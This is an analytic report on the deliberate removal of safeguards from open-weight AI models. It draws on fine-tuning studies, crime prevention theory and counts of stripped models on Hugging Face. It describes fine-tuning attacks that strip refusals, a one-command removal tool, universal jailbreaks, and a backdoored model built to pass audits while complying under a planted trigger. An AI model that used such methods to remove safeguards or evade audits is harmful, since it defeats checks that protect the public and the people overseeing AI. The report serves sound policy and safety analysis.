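# Choosing measures against the deliberate removal of safeguards from open AI models

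## What safeguard removal is, and how it differs from accident

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download, run and alter. The download consists of the model's weights, which are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model responds. Examples include Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and customers use it through an app or a programming interface. Most developers of open-weight models publish the weights but not the training data or training code, so calling these models "open source", as people often do, usually overstates how open they are.

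Open weights have real benefits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts from over 30 countries, notes that researchers can study open-weight models directly, poorer institutions can build on work they could never afford to repeat, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. But open weights also allow deliberate safeguard removal, which means altering a model in order to disable its safeguards. A safeguard is anything built into or around a model to limit its harmful use. A model altered in this way is called a stripped model, and thousands are publicly available.

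Developers, hosting platforms and governments could try various measures against the deliberate removal of safeguards. Choosing among them is harder than it looks, partly because many models lose their safeguards by accident, and the measures that help in those cases are mostly useless against someone who wants to remove them.

### Kinds of safeguard

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* sorts protective measures into three groups, according to where they sit.

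Some safeguards are built into the model itself. The most familiar is trained refusal, where the developer teaches the model to decline harmful requests, such as questions about building a bomb. Data filtering works earlier, when the developer leaves dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

Other safeguards are built around the model, in what engineers call scaffolding. A typical example is a separate program that screens each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user. The remaining safeguards are procedures, such as checking customers' identities, letting outside auditors examine a model before release, or widening access in stages and watching what happens.

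A company with a closed model can use all of these at once. Publishing the weights takes most of them away. The developer no longer sees who is using the model or for what, so identity checks and monitoring lapse, although an audit done before release keeps its value. A filter that comes with the download is just another program, and the user can decline to run it. That leaves the safeguards in the weights, and someone who has the weights can remove trained refusals quickly and cheaply. Data filtering holds up better, since there is no hidden knowledge to switch back on, though a user can still hand the model the missing information in a document. (How much work removal takes, a property known as tamper resistance, varies a good deal between methods.)

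Filters are still useful. The UK institute recommends them for protection against accidental harm and unsophisticated misuse, and as something product makers can build in. They fail only against people prepared to switch them off, a recurring pattern with open-weight safeguards.

### Why a developer cannot take a release back

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this case with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which has over three million downloads a month from a single hosting site. If that model had had a similar fault, OpenAI could have stopped offering it and published a better version, but could not have changed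 or withdrawn the copies people had already downloaded.

Hosting sites can delist a model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, but a motivated person will look for a copy elsewhere. Developers can also release a fix, but it works only if the people building on the model choose to install it, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Someone who has deliberately removed a model's safeguards is very unlikely to install the fix.

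### Deliberate removal and accidental loss

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes a case of deliberate removal, in which a company commissioned a stripped version of an open-weight model from an established producer for commercial release. Everyone involved knew the safeguards were being removed, and the lack of refusals was the model's selling point.

Accidental loss happens when someone weakens or omits safeguards without meaning to. A wrong setting can cause it, as when a programmer installs a model and never turns on the filter that comes with it. The better-studied cause is fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general model into something more specific, such as a tutoring assistant or a customer-service bot.

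*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) drew attention to both accidental and deliberate loss of safeguards. The researchers gathered 330 harmful requests covering 11 categories of prohibited use and had GPT-4 score each model's answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers retrain, scored 5 on 31.8% of the requests after one round of training on a popular collection of ordinary instructions, none of them meant to teach misbehaviour. When the researchers deliberately trained the model to stop refusing, the share of requests on which it scored 5 rose from 1.8% to 91.8%, and a smaller attack cost them under 20 cents. Llama 2, an open-weight model, also became less safe after harmless training.

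Those models are old now, but newer ones mostly hold up no better. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, retrained eight more recent chat models on five harmless datasets, producing 138 altered versions, and measured the share of harmful requests each version complied with. In 84 of the 138, that share rose by at least ten percentage points. In one example, the original Llama-3.1-8B refused to give instructions for robbing a bank. A version trained on 1,600 general instructions began laying out a plan, while one given the same amount of training on school mathematics problems still refused.

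In the study's main experiment, which covered seven models, training on general instructions (including programming ones) weakened refusals in 54 of 63 runs. Training on mathematics problems and medical exam questions did so in only 3 of 42 runs, all with the same model. But the type of data is not a safe guide, because runs that used the same model and data and differed only in their random seed ended up as much as 26 points apart. A firm that tests one run therefore can't rely on the result if it releases a different one.

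The reassuring result for medical data is also less certain than it looks. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that after ordinary training on medical exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 33% to 38% of the requests in three safety tests. Cao and colleagues trained the same model on the same medical dataset, and it complied with at most 1.4% of harmful requests. Different training settings and different ways of judging answers could both contribute to the gap. Cao and colleagues' figure is probably more reliable, because they repeated each run three times and used two AI judges, which agreed on nearly 99% of answers in most of the experimental grid. *RefusalGuard* also proposes a fine-tuning method that preserves refusals, which gives its authors some reason to choose a setup in which ordinary training does damage. Even so, it would be risky for anyone fine-tuning a medical model to rely on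 the lower figure.

Results for published models are just as mixed. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall safety benefit from specialist medical training. One family of medical models, UltraMedical, became consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe. The paper suggests that training on clinical questions rewards a model for following instructions, which can weaken its tendency to refuse. It recommends making safety testing a mandatory part of developing such models.

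A low refusal rate in a finished model does not show whether its maker meant to remove the safeguards. The most compliant model in the study by Cao and colleagues went along with 91.7% of harmful requests after harmless training, up from an already fairly permissive 24.3%. Qi and colleagues reached 91.8% by deliberate attack. The two teams used different tests and scored answers differently, so the close match is partly a coincidence, but both harmless training and deliberate attack can leave a model highly compliant. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as how the publisher describes the model or what a customer ordered.

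### The person who knows and does not care

Some cases fall between deliberate removal and accident. Suppose a small company fine-tunes an open-weight model to answer customers' questions. Its engineer has read that fine-tuning tends to weaken refusals, but skips the safety test because the launch is on Monday. This is not deliberate removal, because the engineer did not set out to disable anything, but it is hard to call it an accident when the engineer knew of the risk.

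The literature has no settled name for what the engineer does, knowing the risk but indifferent to it. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024), published by the non-profit Partnership on AI, separates "reckless use" from intentional misuse and gives the removal of safeguards as its example of misuse. But it uses "reckless" to mean misguided or uninformed, which describes someone who does not know the risk. Qi and colleagues use "reckless" for training with badly chosen settings, and Casper and colleagues write of "malicious or negligent" use. None of these terms quite fits the engineer.

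When choosing measures, it helps to ask what would change the person's behaviour. Indifferent people will not resist a protection that has no drawbacks for them, but they will not seek one out either. Telling them about a risk they have already dismissed achieves little.

| Measure | Does not know | Knows and does not care | Wants the safeguards gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe defaults, such as training software that adds examples of refusal automatically | Protects them without any effort | Protects them while leaving it on is the easier option | Turns it off |
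| Documentation of the risk | Explains what to check | Repeats what they already know | Changes nothing |
| Retesting after training | Reveals the loss before release | Helps if a customer, platform or law demands the result | Confirms that the removal worked |

Some evidence supports the first row. Qi and colleagues added examples of refusal to the harmless instructions that had damaged GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the share of worst-scoring answers fell from 31.8% to about 20%. Doubling the number of added examples from 500 to 1,000 didn't help further, and the model remained less safe than the original. A safe default therefore recovers part of the loss, but a developer who relies on it still needs to test the model.

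Oddly, the same remedy did more against the deliberate attack, where it cut the share from 91.8% to 23.0%. This benefit does not carry over to open-weight models. OpenAI controls the training of its closed models and can add the protective examples regardless of the customer's wishes. Someone who downloads an open-weight model chooses the training data themselves, and if they are trying to remove refusals, they will not add examples of refusing.

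The case for retesting is stronger when people act in good faith, because the damage is easy to miss. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn in *Beyond the Binary* that standard evaluations often fail to flag safeguards that well-meaning users have weakened. A retest aimed at harmful requests would catch many such cases. Retesting is much weaker against an adversary. Qi and colleagues prepared a model that would have passed an ordinary audit, giving the worst kind of answer to only 4.2% of the requests, but that gave such answers to 63.3% under a condition they had planted in advance.

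Accidental loss of safeguards matters in its own right, and these easy measures are worth taking to prevent it. But a fall in accidents is not evidence that the measures work against deliberate removal, and a study that counts all weakened models together cannot show whether accidental loss or deliberate removal has changed.

### From producer to user

Few of the people who use a stripped model made it themselves. A producer removes the safeguards and publishes the result. A redistributor then repackages it, usually compressing it to run easily on an ordinary computer. An application developer may build it into a program or website, and the user types in the requests. The company that trained the original model comes before these four in the chain, and hosting platforms distribute the files among them.

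The commissioned model spread to people who had no connection with the buyer. After its release, other people published 73 repackaged copies. 10a Labs also found 77 public software projects that used either that model or the company's online service.

Srikumar and colleagues stress that the four stages can overlap, run in parallel or repeat, and that one organisation may fill several roles. A hobbyist can remove a model's safeguards, compress the model and use it at home without publishing anything. The whole chain then involves only one person, and no platform can detect it.

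People can use a model whose safeguards have been removed without having the skill to remove them. Tse and colleagues distinguish four levels of ability, from ordinary users who never touch the weights to groups with resources comparable to a developer's. A professional team can do the difficult part once, and everyone at the lower levels can download the result. Making removal harder may therefore not hinder most users of stripped models, who would not have attempted it themselves. It could still reduce the number of people who produce them, particularly for the largest models, which take substantial computing power and expertise to alter or even to run.

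### Three things a measure might reduce

"Reducing safeguard removal" can mean fewer acts of removal, fewer stripped models easily available, or less harm done with them. One can fall without the others. If ten producers each publish a stripped version of the same model, and a threat of prosecution stops nine of them, acts of removal fall by 90%. But users can still download the tenth version, and redistributors can copy it as often as they like, so availability barely changes.

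If the main hosting platforms delisted models stripped of their safeguards, along with repackaged copies, casual users would have a harder time finding one, even if producers carried on as before. The natural measure of success would be how easily an ordinary person can still get a working copy, since a count of new safeguard removals would not reflect this effect.

Most people ultimately care about harm, which is only loosely related to the other two. A stripped model may never help anyone do anything dangerous, and its owner may only have been tired of it refusing harmless or legitimate requests. But some altered models do serious damage. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A policy that removed a thousand little-used text models but left those image models available would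 improve the statistics but protect hardly anyone. Removing a stripped model also achieves little if its users can get the same help from another tool that is just as cheap. Some measures reduce harm without targeting the models. For example, DNA suppliers can check orders for dangerous sequences, and these checks apply whether the customer got advice from a stripped model, an intact one or a textbook.

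## How crime prevention theory explains the choice to remove a safeguard

Situational crime prevention means studying and changing the circumstances in which people decide to commit a particular offence. Much of criminology is instead about what turns a person into an offender. A steering lock, for example, makes a car harder to steal without addressing the thief's upbringing or debts.

The College of Policing's *What is situational crime prevention?* (2022), a guide from the professional body for police in England and Wales, traces the approach to two theories. Under rational choice theory, people decide whether and how to offend by looking for the most reward at the least risk. Under routine activities theory, a crime needs a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian, such as a security guard or a lock. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model has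 the target on their own computer, and the only guardian is any safeguards the developer built into the weights.

Both theories cover petty misconduct as well as serious crime. That makes them easier to apply to safeguard removal, which may break a law, a licence term or no rule at all.

### Five families of measures

The standard list of 25 techniques comes from Cornish and Clarke (2003), in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*. An earlier list by Clarke had 16, and Richard Wortley, writing from environmental psychology, objected that it took the offender's motive for granted. He argued that a setting can also create the motive, for instance through crowding, frustration or pressure from friends. Cornish and Clarke thought this happened less often than Wortley did, but they added a family of five techniques for reducing provocations. They also expanded each of the four older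 families from four techniques to five.

The table follows the grid in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention* and adds one possible AI measure for each family of techniques. Including a measure does not mean that it works.

| Family | Techniques | Example from ordinary life | Candidate AI measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise effort | Harden targets, control access, screen exits, deflect offenders, control tools and weapons | Steering locks | Train the model so that removing its refusals takes much more work |
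| Raise risk | Extend guardianship, assist natural surveillance, reduce anonymity, use place managers, strengthen formal surveillance | Identity badges for taxi drivers | Check the identity of anyone who publishes an altered model on a hosting platform |
| Reduce rewards | Conceal targets, remove targets, identify property, disrupt markets, deny benefits | Removable car radios | Filter dangerous material out of the training data |
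| Reduce provocations | Reduce frustration and stress, avoid disputes, reduce emotional arousal, neutralise peer pressure, discourage imitation | Efficient queues | Cut needless refusals, meaning refusals of harmless or legitimate requests |
| Remove excuses | Set rules, post instructions, alert conscience, assist compliance, control drugs and alcohol | Litter bins | Offer an approval process for researchers who need a less restricted model |

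The sorting is rough. Data filtering reduces the reward for someone who lacks the dangerous knowledge, but it mostly adds effort for someone who can supply the missing documents. Cornish and Clarke accept this overlap because one feature of a setting can affect people differently. A roadside speed display may make one driver feel guilty and another suspect a camera.

Cornish and Clarke also describe three simplified types of offender, which can overlap in a real person. "Predatory" offenders have already decided to offend and have few scruples, so only effort, risk and reward affect them. "Mundane" offenders are mostly law-abiding people who cheat on their expenses or drive too fast, and need an excuse to feel comfortable doing so. "Provoked" offenders react to pressure or frustration. Someone who wants a model without safeguards to help run a fraud resembles a predatory offender, while a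 novelist whose model keeps refusing to write a murder scene is closer to a provoked one.

Cornish and Clarke consider removing excuses and reducing provocations the weaker families of techniques, because these work mainly on beginners and on people who were only half-inclined to offend. They also warn that petty or unenforceable rules can antagonise even mundane offenders. A developer who responds to safeguard removal by making the next model refuse more often could antagonise people in the same way.

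### The decision as a sum

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974) gives an economist's version of rational choice, in which a person commits an offence if it offers more than they could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. In this account, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but different costs and benefits, so Becker saw no need for a special theory of the criminal mind.

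Let *Y* be the gain from an offence, *p* the probability of conviction and *f* the penalty, and let *U* stand for the satisfaction a person gets from a given outcome. The expected satisfaction from offending is then *p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*). For someone who is risk neutral, meaning that they value a gamble at its average outcome, this simplifies to *Y* − *pf*. Splitting the gain into benefit and effort, and adding a moral cost, gives a rule that is easy to apply to AI models. A person removes a safeguard if

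benefit > effort + (probability of being caught × penalty) + moral cost

The idea that moral feelings can deter a producer from removing a safeguard draws on *Conscience, Significant Others, and Rational Choice*, in which Grasmick and Bursik extended deterrence theory to include shame and embarrassment. They treat both as penalties that, like a fine, can vary in certainty and severity. A producer who publishes under a pseudonym can avoid embarrassment in front of colleagues, but not a guilty conscience.

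Suppose a producer has a 0.001 probability of being caught and faces a penalty of 1,000 units, so the expected penalty is 1 unit. Doubling the penalty would raise the expected penalty to 2 units. Raising the probability of being caught to 0.1 instead would raise the expected penalty to 100 units.

The increase in probability had the larger effect here because the probability rose a hundredfold while the penalty only doubled. Doubling the probability would also have added 1, and a hundredfold increase in the penalty would also have added 99. In this rule, equal proportional changes in the probability and the penalty have equal effects, so a claim that certainty matters more than severity needs evidence from outside the rule.

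Becker also noticed that people with experience of the courts commonly believed the chance of conviction mattered more than the size of the punishment, but that none of the prominent theories explained why. Becker's explanation was that people differ in their attitude to risk. A 10% chance of a fine of 1,000 and a 5% chance of a fine of 2,000 both cost 100 on average. People who enjoy a gamble would rather face the smaller chance of the larger fine, so extra certainty deters them more than a proportional increase in severity. People who dread a large loss are deterred more by the increase in severity. Which kind of person is more common among offenders is an empirical question, and Tyler (2024) reads the research as showing that the likelihood of punishment deters most, followed by its speed and then its severity.

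If producers of stripped models respond mainly to the certainty of punishment, harsher penalties would achieve very little unless more producers were caught. Becker showed that if offenders were risk neutral, a government could save money by catching very few of them and punishing those few very severely. This approach is tempting when producers are anonymous, because finding them is hard and raising the legal penalty is easy.

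Nagin, Solow and Lum point out that the probability of being caught depends closely on the particular opportunity, even within one street, and that deterrence research commonly neglects this. Someone who removes a model's safeguards at home and keeps the model there runs almost no risk of detection. Publishing it from a traceable account is riskier, but it also brings benefits that private use does not, such as a reputation or a paid commission like the one 10a Labs described. Removing and publishing are therefore separate decisions, each with its own risks and benefits. Identity checks on a hosting platform affect the decision to publish but have almost no effect on private removal.

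### What copying changes

A thief who defeats a steering lock gets one car, and the next thief has to defeat another lock. Once someone removes an open-weight model's safeguards and publishes the result, later users only have to find the file and get it running.

Making a safeguard harder to remove protects a model only if removal takes more effort than the most motivated capable person will put in. Suppose removal takes 100 units of effort. One hobbyist would put in up to 150 units to get an unrestricted model, and a thousand other people would put in up to 30 each. The hobbyist removes the safeguard and publishes the model, which the others can then get for perhaps 1 unit of effort each. If the developer makes removal take 140 units, the hobbyist has to work longer, but the others can still get the model as easily as before. At 160 units the hobbyist gives up, and the other thousand go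 without.

The same problem appears with probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people could each strip the safeguards from a particular model and publish it, and that each succeeds independently with probability *q*. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − *q*)^1000, so the chance that at least one stripped copy appears is 1 − (1 − *q*)^1000.

| Each person's chance of success (*q*) | Expected number of stripped versions | Chance that at least one appears |
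|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | Almost exactly 100% |
| 1% | 10 | Above 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 1 | About 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | About 10% |

A measure that cuts *q* from 10% to 1% prevents 90 of the 100 expected removals, but a user looking for a stripped copy would hardly notice. The chance of a copy appearing drops to one half only when *q* falls to about 0.07%. The 10% chance in the last row may also rise over time. If *q* is the chance of success in a single year and the same people keep trying, a *q* of 0.01% gives a 63% chance of a stripped copy within ten years. The delay could still be useful, because the model may be so outdated by then that few people want it.

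People's chances of success are probably not independent, and allowing for this can change the answer in either direction. Suppose there is an even chance that a new protection defeats all 1,000 people, and that otherwise each has a 2% chance of success. The average *q* is still 1%, but the chance of a stripped copy appearing is now about 50%, because everyone faces the same obstacle and may fail together. This favours protections built into the weights, if developers can make them strong enough. But producers also share methods, so once one person gets past a common obstacle, others may soon follow.

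The formula underestimates the risk when people differ in skill. If 999 of the 1,000 people have no chance of success and one expert is certain to succeed, the average *q* is 0.1%. The formula then gives a 63% chance of a stripped copy, when the true figure is 100%. A programme that discouraged every amateur would deter 999 people and still leave the expert's copy online.

Copying also makes the motives of minor offenders more important. Cornish and Clarke put less weight on provocations and excuses partly because these tend to influence people who commit less serious offences. That is reasonable for most offences, because a minor offender doesn't usually make serious crime easier for others. But a novelist who removes a model's safeguards out of irritation and publishes the result makes it available to anyone who wants to use it for fraud. Reducing needless refusals might therefore reduce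 the number of people who supply dangerous users, although by the arithmetic above it would have to dissuade nearly all suppliers before availability fell much.

### Where misuse can still be interrupted

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) starts from the harm instead of the decision. It divides misuse into a "Misuse Chain" with three stages. First, someone acquires the capability, which usually means an AI model plus other things, such as chemicals or convincing social media accounts. The misuse then causes harm, for example when people see a fake image and believe it. Afterwards, society can respond by punishing the person responsible or changing the rules.

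Safeguard removal belongs to the capability stage because it restores abilities that the developer tried to withhold. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose safety filter was trivial to switch off.

The later stages of misuse do not depend on the model's safeguards. Social media platforms can compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images, whichever model or camera produced them. Legislators can also put pressure on companies that enable misuse without taking part in it. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of a US law that lets cardholders challenge unauthorised charges above $50, which gives banks a reason to invest in security. A similar rule for hosting platforms could encourage them to check altered models more closely, but also to delete harmless ones as a precaution.

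According to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), current risk management techniques all have flaws, but combining safeguards in training, in products and after deployment can protect much better than any one of them. Combining safeguards works best when an attacker has to get past each one in turn, but someone who has downloaded the weights does not have to do this.

Protections also hinder honest users, a conflict that Anderljung and Hazell call the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff". They assess it by multiplying two ratios. The first is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use. The second, the targetedness ratio, is the share of misuse that a restriction prevents divided by the share of legitimate use that it prevents. If the harm is a tenth of the value, and a restriction prevents 90% of misuse and 9% of legitimate use, the product is 0.1 ×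 10 = 1, so the harm prevented equals the value lost.

If a copy without the restriction appears and most people with bad intentions switch to it, the restriction prevents only 9% of misuse, while honest users who stay with the official model still lose 9% of its value. The product falls to 0.1, and the restriction does ten times as much damage as good. A safeguard that was worthwhile on a closed model can therefore do more harm than good on an open-weight one.

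*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to measure the effort term. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's example concerns an imaginary AI assistant that stays on its developer's computers, and the paper does not cover arguments about open-weight models.

In the example, the developer pays a group of testers to get past the safeguards and obtain answers to a representative set of harmful requests. Each tester's results form an "evasion cost curve", which relates the time spent on evasion to the number of requests answered. The developer adds time for account bans and extrapolates the curves. Experts then estimate how a novice's chance of causing large-scale harm grows with the time spent, and how long novices would be willing to keep trying.

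A novice who needs answers to 200 requests and makes 10 a day would need 20 days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards adds 40 days, the novice needs 60 days to reach the same chance of success. If most novices give up after a month, the safeguards prevent most of the harm, even though a determined person can evade them. In the decision rule, the added time is the effort, and the novice's patience indicates the size of the benefit.

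Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false. For example, it assumes that attempts are independent, but people share ways around safeguards. They therefore simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets the AI model to answer any request. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level, so a developer who could repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would act in time.

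A published stripped model is like a universal jailbreak that the developer can never fix. The extra 40 days shrink to the time it takes to download the model and set it up. The developer can influence the outcome only through decisions made before release, above all how much help the model can give once its refusals are gone. Data filtering lowers the novice's chance of success even when evasion takes no effort. Better defences elsewhere in society, such as more secure computer networks, can also lower it.

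### People who do not do the sum

The decision rule depends on how likely people think they are to be caught, and they are often wrong. Tyler concludes that estimates of risk often, but not always, have a significant effect on how frequently people break rules. In the earlier example, a producer who wrongly put the probability of being caught at 0.1 would act as if the expected penalty were 100 units, when it was really 1. A producer who had never heard of anyone being caught might put the probability at zero, and the expected penalty would then seem to be zero however large the actual penalty was. Enforcement that nobody hears about will therefore deter few people beyond those it catches.

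Impulsive choices are harder to explain with this rule. Van Winden and Ash (2012) argue that treating crime as a fully rational calculation gives useful insights into incentives but predicts many kinds of criminal behaviour badly. *Thinking About Punishment* notes that people also differ in how they weigh the present against the future. A possible fine next year may matter little compared with getting an answer tonight. Cornish and Clarke acknowledge that decisions are sometimes shortened and incomplete, especially under the influence of drugs or strong emotion, but they see no reason to stop analysing the steps.

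Impulse probably matters more in using a model without safeguards than in producing one. Removing the safeguards from a large model takes equipment and planning, which leaves time to reconsider. But someone annoyed by a refusal can download an already stripped model the same evening, and a small inconvenience at that moment may deter them more than a severe but distant penalty.

Other people act from principle. Some may believe that a company should not decide what a program on their own computer will answer. For them the moral cost is negative, because they would feel worse about leaving the safeguards in place. A producer with a benefit of 20 units, an effort of 40, an expected penalty of 1 and no moral feelings either way faces total costs of 41 and does nothing. A moral cost of −30 reduces the total to 11, which is less than the benefit, so the producer goes ahead. Punishment could even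 improve such a person's standing, because some audiences approve of an offence, as *Thinking About Punishment* observes.

This flexibility is also a weakness. An analyst who can set the moral cost after the event, at whatever value fits, can explain any choice but cannot predict one. Cornish and Clarke admit that their perspective tends to force everything into its own terms, and they defend it as a "good-enough" theory for practical prevention. For safeguard removal, that defence holds only if researchers establish how much work removal takes, how often anyone faces a penalty and what reasons producers give, and do so separately from the choices these factors are meant to explain.

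## What counts of public repositories show about who removes safeguards

Producers of stripped models mostly publish them openly on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Each model there has a public folder, called a repository, with a description and usually a download count. Many producers put a word such as "uncensored" in the name because their audience searches for it. Researchers can therefore count stripped models without running them, and several teams have done so.

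The most detailed count comes from 10a Labs, whose data run from January 2024 to early March 2026. The team searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and collected everything on 15 accounts known for publishing many models with their safeguards removed. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 candidate repositories into categories and rejected 30% as irrelevant. The other 12,360 were 3,471 original stripped models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 blends of stripped models with other models, and 178 datasets that GPT-5 classed as malicious.

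Nobody checked a sample of these decisions by hand, so the error rate is unknown. The totals also count repositories rather than distinct models, so a producer who uploads a model and later a slightly revised version adds two to the 3,471.

### Many producers, few redistributors

10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that had produced a stripped model, and 61% of them had published only one. Those roughly 640 models make up less than a fifth of the original stripped models, while 22 accounts made 31%. If a warning or a rule had deterred every one-time producer, more than four-fifths of the originals would still exist.

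These figures leave out people who remove a model's safeguards but publish nothing, and they could easily outnumber the producers. Orr (2026) reported in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* that a removal tool released in late 2025 had 17,800 stars by April 2026 on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A star is only a bookmark and doesn't show that someone used the tool, but there were about 17 stars for every producer account that 10a Labs found.

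Redistribution is more concentrated than production. At least 1,011 accounts repackaged stripped models, but three of them made 52% of the copies. The largest made 2,905 copies, using a partly automated process and a public page where people can request a conversion. The third-largest belongs to a student who has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, very few of them stripped. Only 24% of producers also redistribute, and 10a Labs saw no sign that the two groups coordinate.

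10a Labs calls redistribution the narrowest point in the chain and argues that action there would affect more of the supply than similar action against producers. That may be right, but a share of copies is weak evidence for it, because a user needs only one copy that works. If a popular model has five compressed copies and three come from the big redistributors, users could still download the other two after those three were removed. The study doesn't report how many models would have had no compressed copy without those three accounts. It also doesn't show that the accounts would be hard to replace. They may not be, because compressing a model takes standard software and much less skill than altering one.

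The number of copies per original also varies widely around the average of 2.4. One producer's 192 models account for about 1,800 of the copies, and without that producer the average falls to about 1.9. The second-largest redistributor and its models have since disappeared from Hugging Face. Researchers could learn a lot by checking how many of its 936 copies have an equivalent elsewhere.

Sokhansanj (2025) found in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* that downloads are concentrated too. Five accounts received 60.6% of the downloads that Hugging Face had recorded for 8,608 repositories, and 20 accounts received 85.8%. (The article's abstract gives the first figure for the top 5% of accounts, but the main text shows that it is for the top five.) Compressed models made up 47.5% of the repositories but only 10.1% of the downloads, which would make redistributors much less important than 10a Labs believes.

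The 10.1% share of downloads for compressed copies seems too low, though. The account that tops 10a Labs' list of redistributors specialises in compressed copies, and it also tops Sokhansanj's list, with 21.5% of all downloads. That is about twice the share reported for all compressed copies together. A likely cause is that Sokhansanj inferred compression from labels and treated models without a label as uncompressed.

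### When removal suddenly became easier

According to 10a Labs, removing a model's safeguards before November 2025 required a working knowledge of the model's internals. The tool released late that year reduced the job to a single command. This change serves as a rough, unplanned test of how much the effort required matters.

Producers published about 89 original stripped models a month in the 22 months before the tool appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of producer accounts grew from roughly 640 to 1,055, as the rate of new accounts rose from about 29 a month to 92. The October data include no models made with the tool, but the November data include 132, or 55.5% of that month's originals. Just under half of the tool's users stopped after one model, compared with 69% to 75% of people who removed safeguards through further training, even though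 the tool's users had had far less time to publish a second.

There was no control group, so some of the increase may have other causes. The tool accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. If its share was similar throughout the four and a half months, producers were making about 155 models a month without it, up from the earlier 89. In that case, output would have grown even without the tool, which roughly doubled it rather than nearly quadrupling it. Even a doubling could be too high if some of the tool's users would otherwise have used an older method. It could also be too low, because 21% of all originals have no record of the technique used and another 17% name only a general method, so some of the 155 may also have been made with the tool.

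An average over 22 months can also hide a rising trend. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* that the number of new "uncensored" models on Hugging Face rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. If original models followed the same path, their output was already far above 89 a month just before the tool appeared. But Sokhansanj, whose data go up to September 2025, saw growth slowing by then, which makes it harder to treat the November jump as a continuation of that trend. Both counts consist largely of compressed copies, so neither is conclusive about how the output of original models was changing.

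Another possible cause is that people had new models to modify. Sokhansanj noticed that earlier jumps in the count tended to follow the release of major open-weight models, and 10a Labs did not adjust for releases.

Demand was growing too. 10a Labs counted about 30 new applications built around stripped models each month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, several months before the tool existed, so producers may partly have been responding to a larger audience. 10a Labs links the growth in applications to an online registry that lets people install a ready-packaged model with one command. The registry appears in the instructions of 43% of the applications, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. That link also rests on timing alone, and AI coding assistants were making small programs of every kind quicker to write in the same period.

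Orr shows that the tool had few stars until February 2026, when the number rose steeply. The November jump must therefore have come from a fairly small group of early users. One account used the tool on 72 model families in 79 days. 10a Labs stopped collecting data in early March, so its figures barely cover the months when the tool reached a wider public.

A better test would compare stripped models with ordinary variants of the same base models over the same months, or with stripped versions of models the tool could not handle. Even so, a rise from nothing to more than half of all output within one month is hard to explain by gradual growth or a new model release. The tool very probably increased production substantially.

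When 89 new stripped models appeared each month, someone who wanted a stripped version of a popular small model could probably already find one. The additional models gave users more choice and perhaps a shorter wait after each new release, but they did not necessarily make stripped models much easier to get.

Sokhansanj also has some evidence on what happens when removing safeguards takes more effort. Microsoft's Phi models made up 3.5% of the repositories created before March 2025 and 1.4% of those created later, although Microsoft continued to release new versions. Sokhansanj suggests that Phi's safeguards are unusually hard to remove, but people may also have preferred other models. Over the same period, the share based on Alibaba's Qwen models rose from 16.6% to 32.1%, and the share based on Google's Gemma rose from 4.2% to 11.9%. If Phi's resistance did discourage producers, many could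 have switched to an easier model, which criminologists call displacement. A developer that makes its models harder to strip should expect some displacement unless its competitors do the same.

### Why the totals disagree

An NPR report published by Michigan Public, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), put the number of models stripped of safeguards on Hugging Face at over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024. The four counts measure different things.

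| Source | Data up to | Total | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | Stripped models, compressed copies, and ordinary models that never had safeguards |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Text models found through keywords, among them "roleplay" |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 12,360 | Originals, compressed copies, blends and 178 datasets, from January 2024 onwards |
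| Michigan Public | May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Models made with one method of removal |

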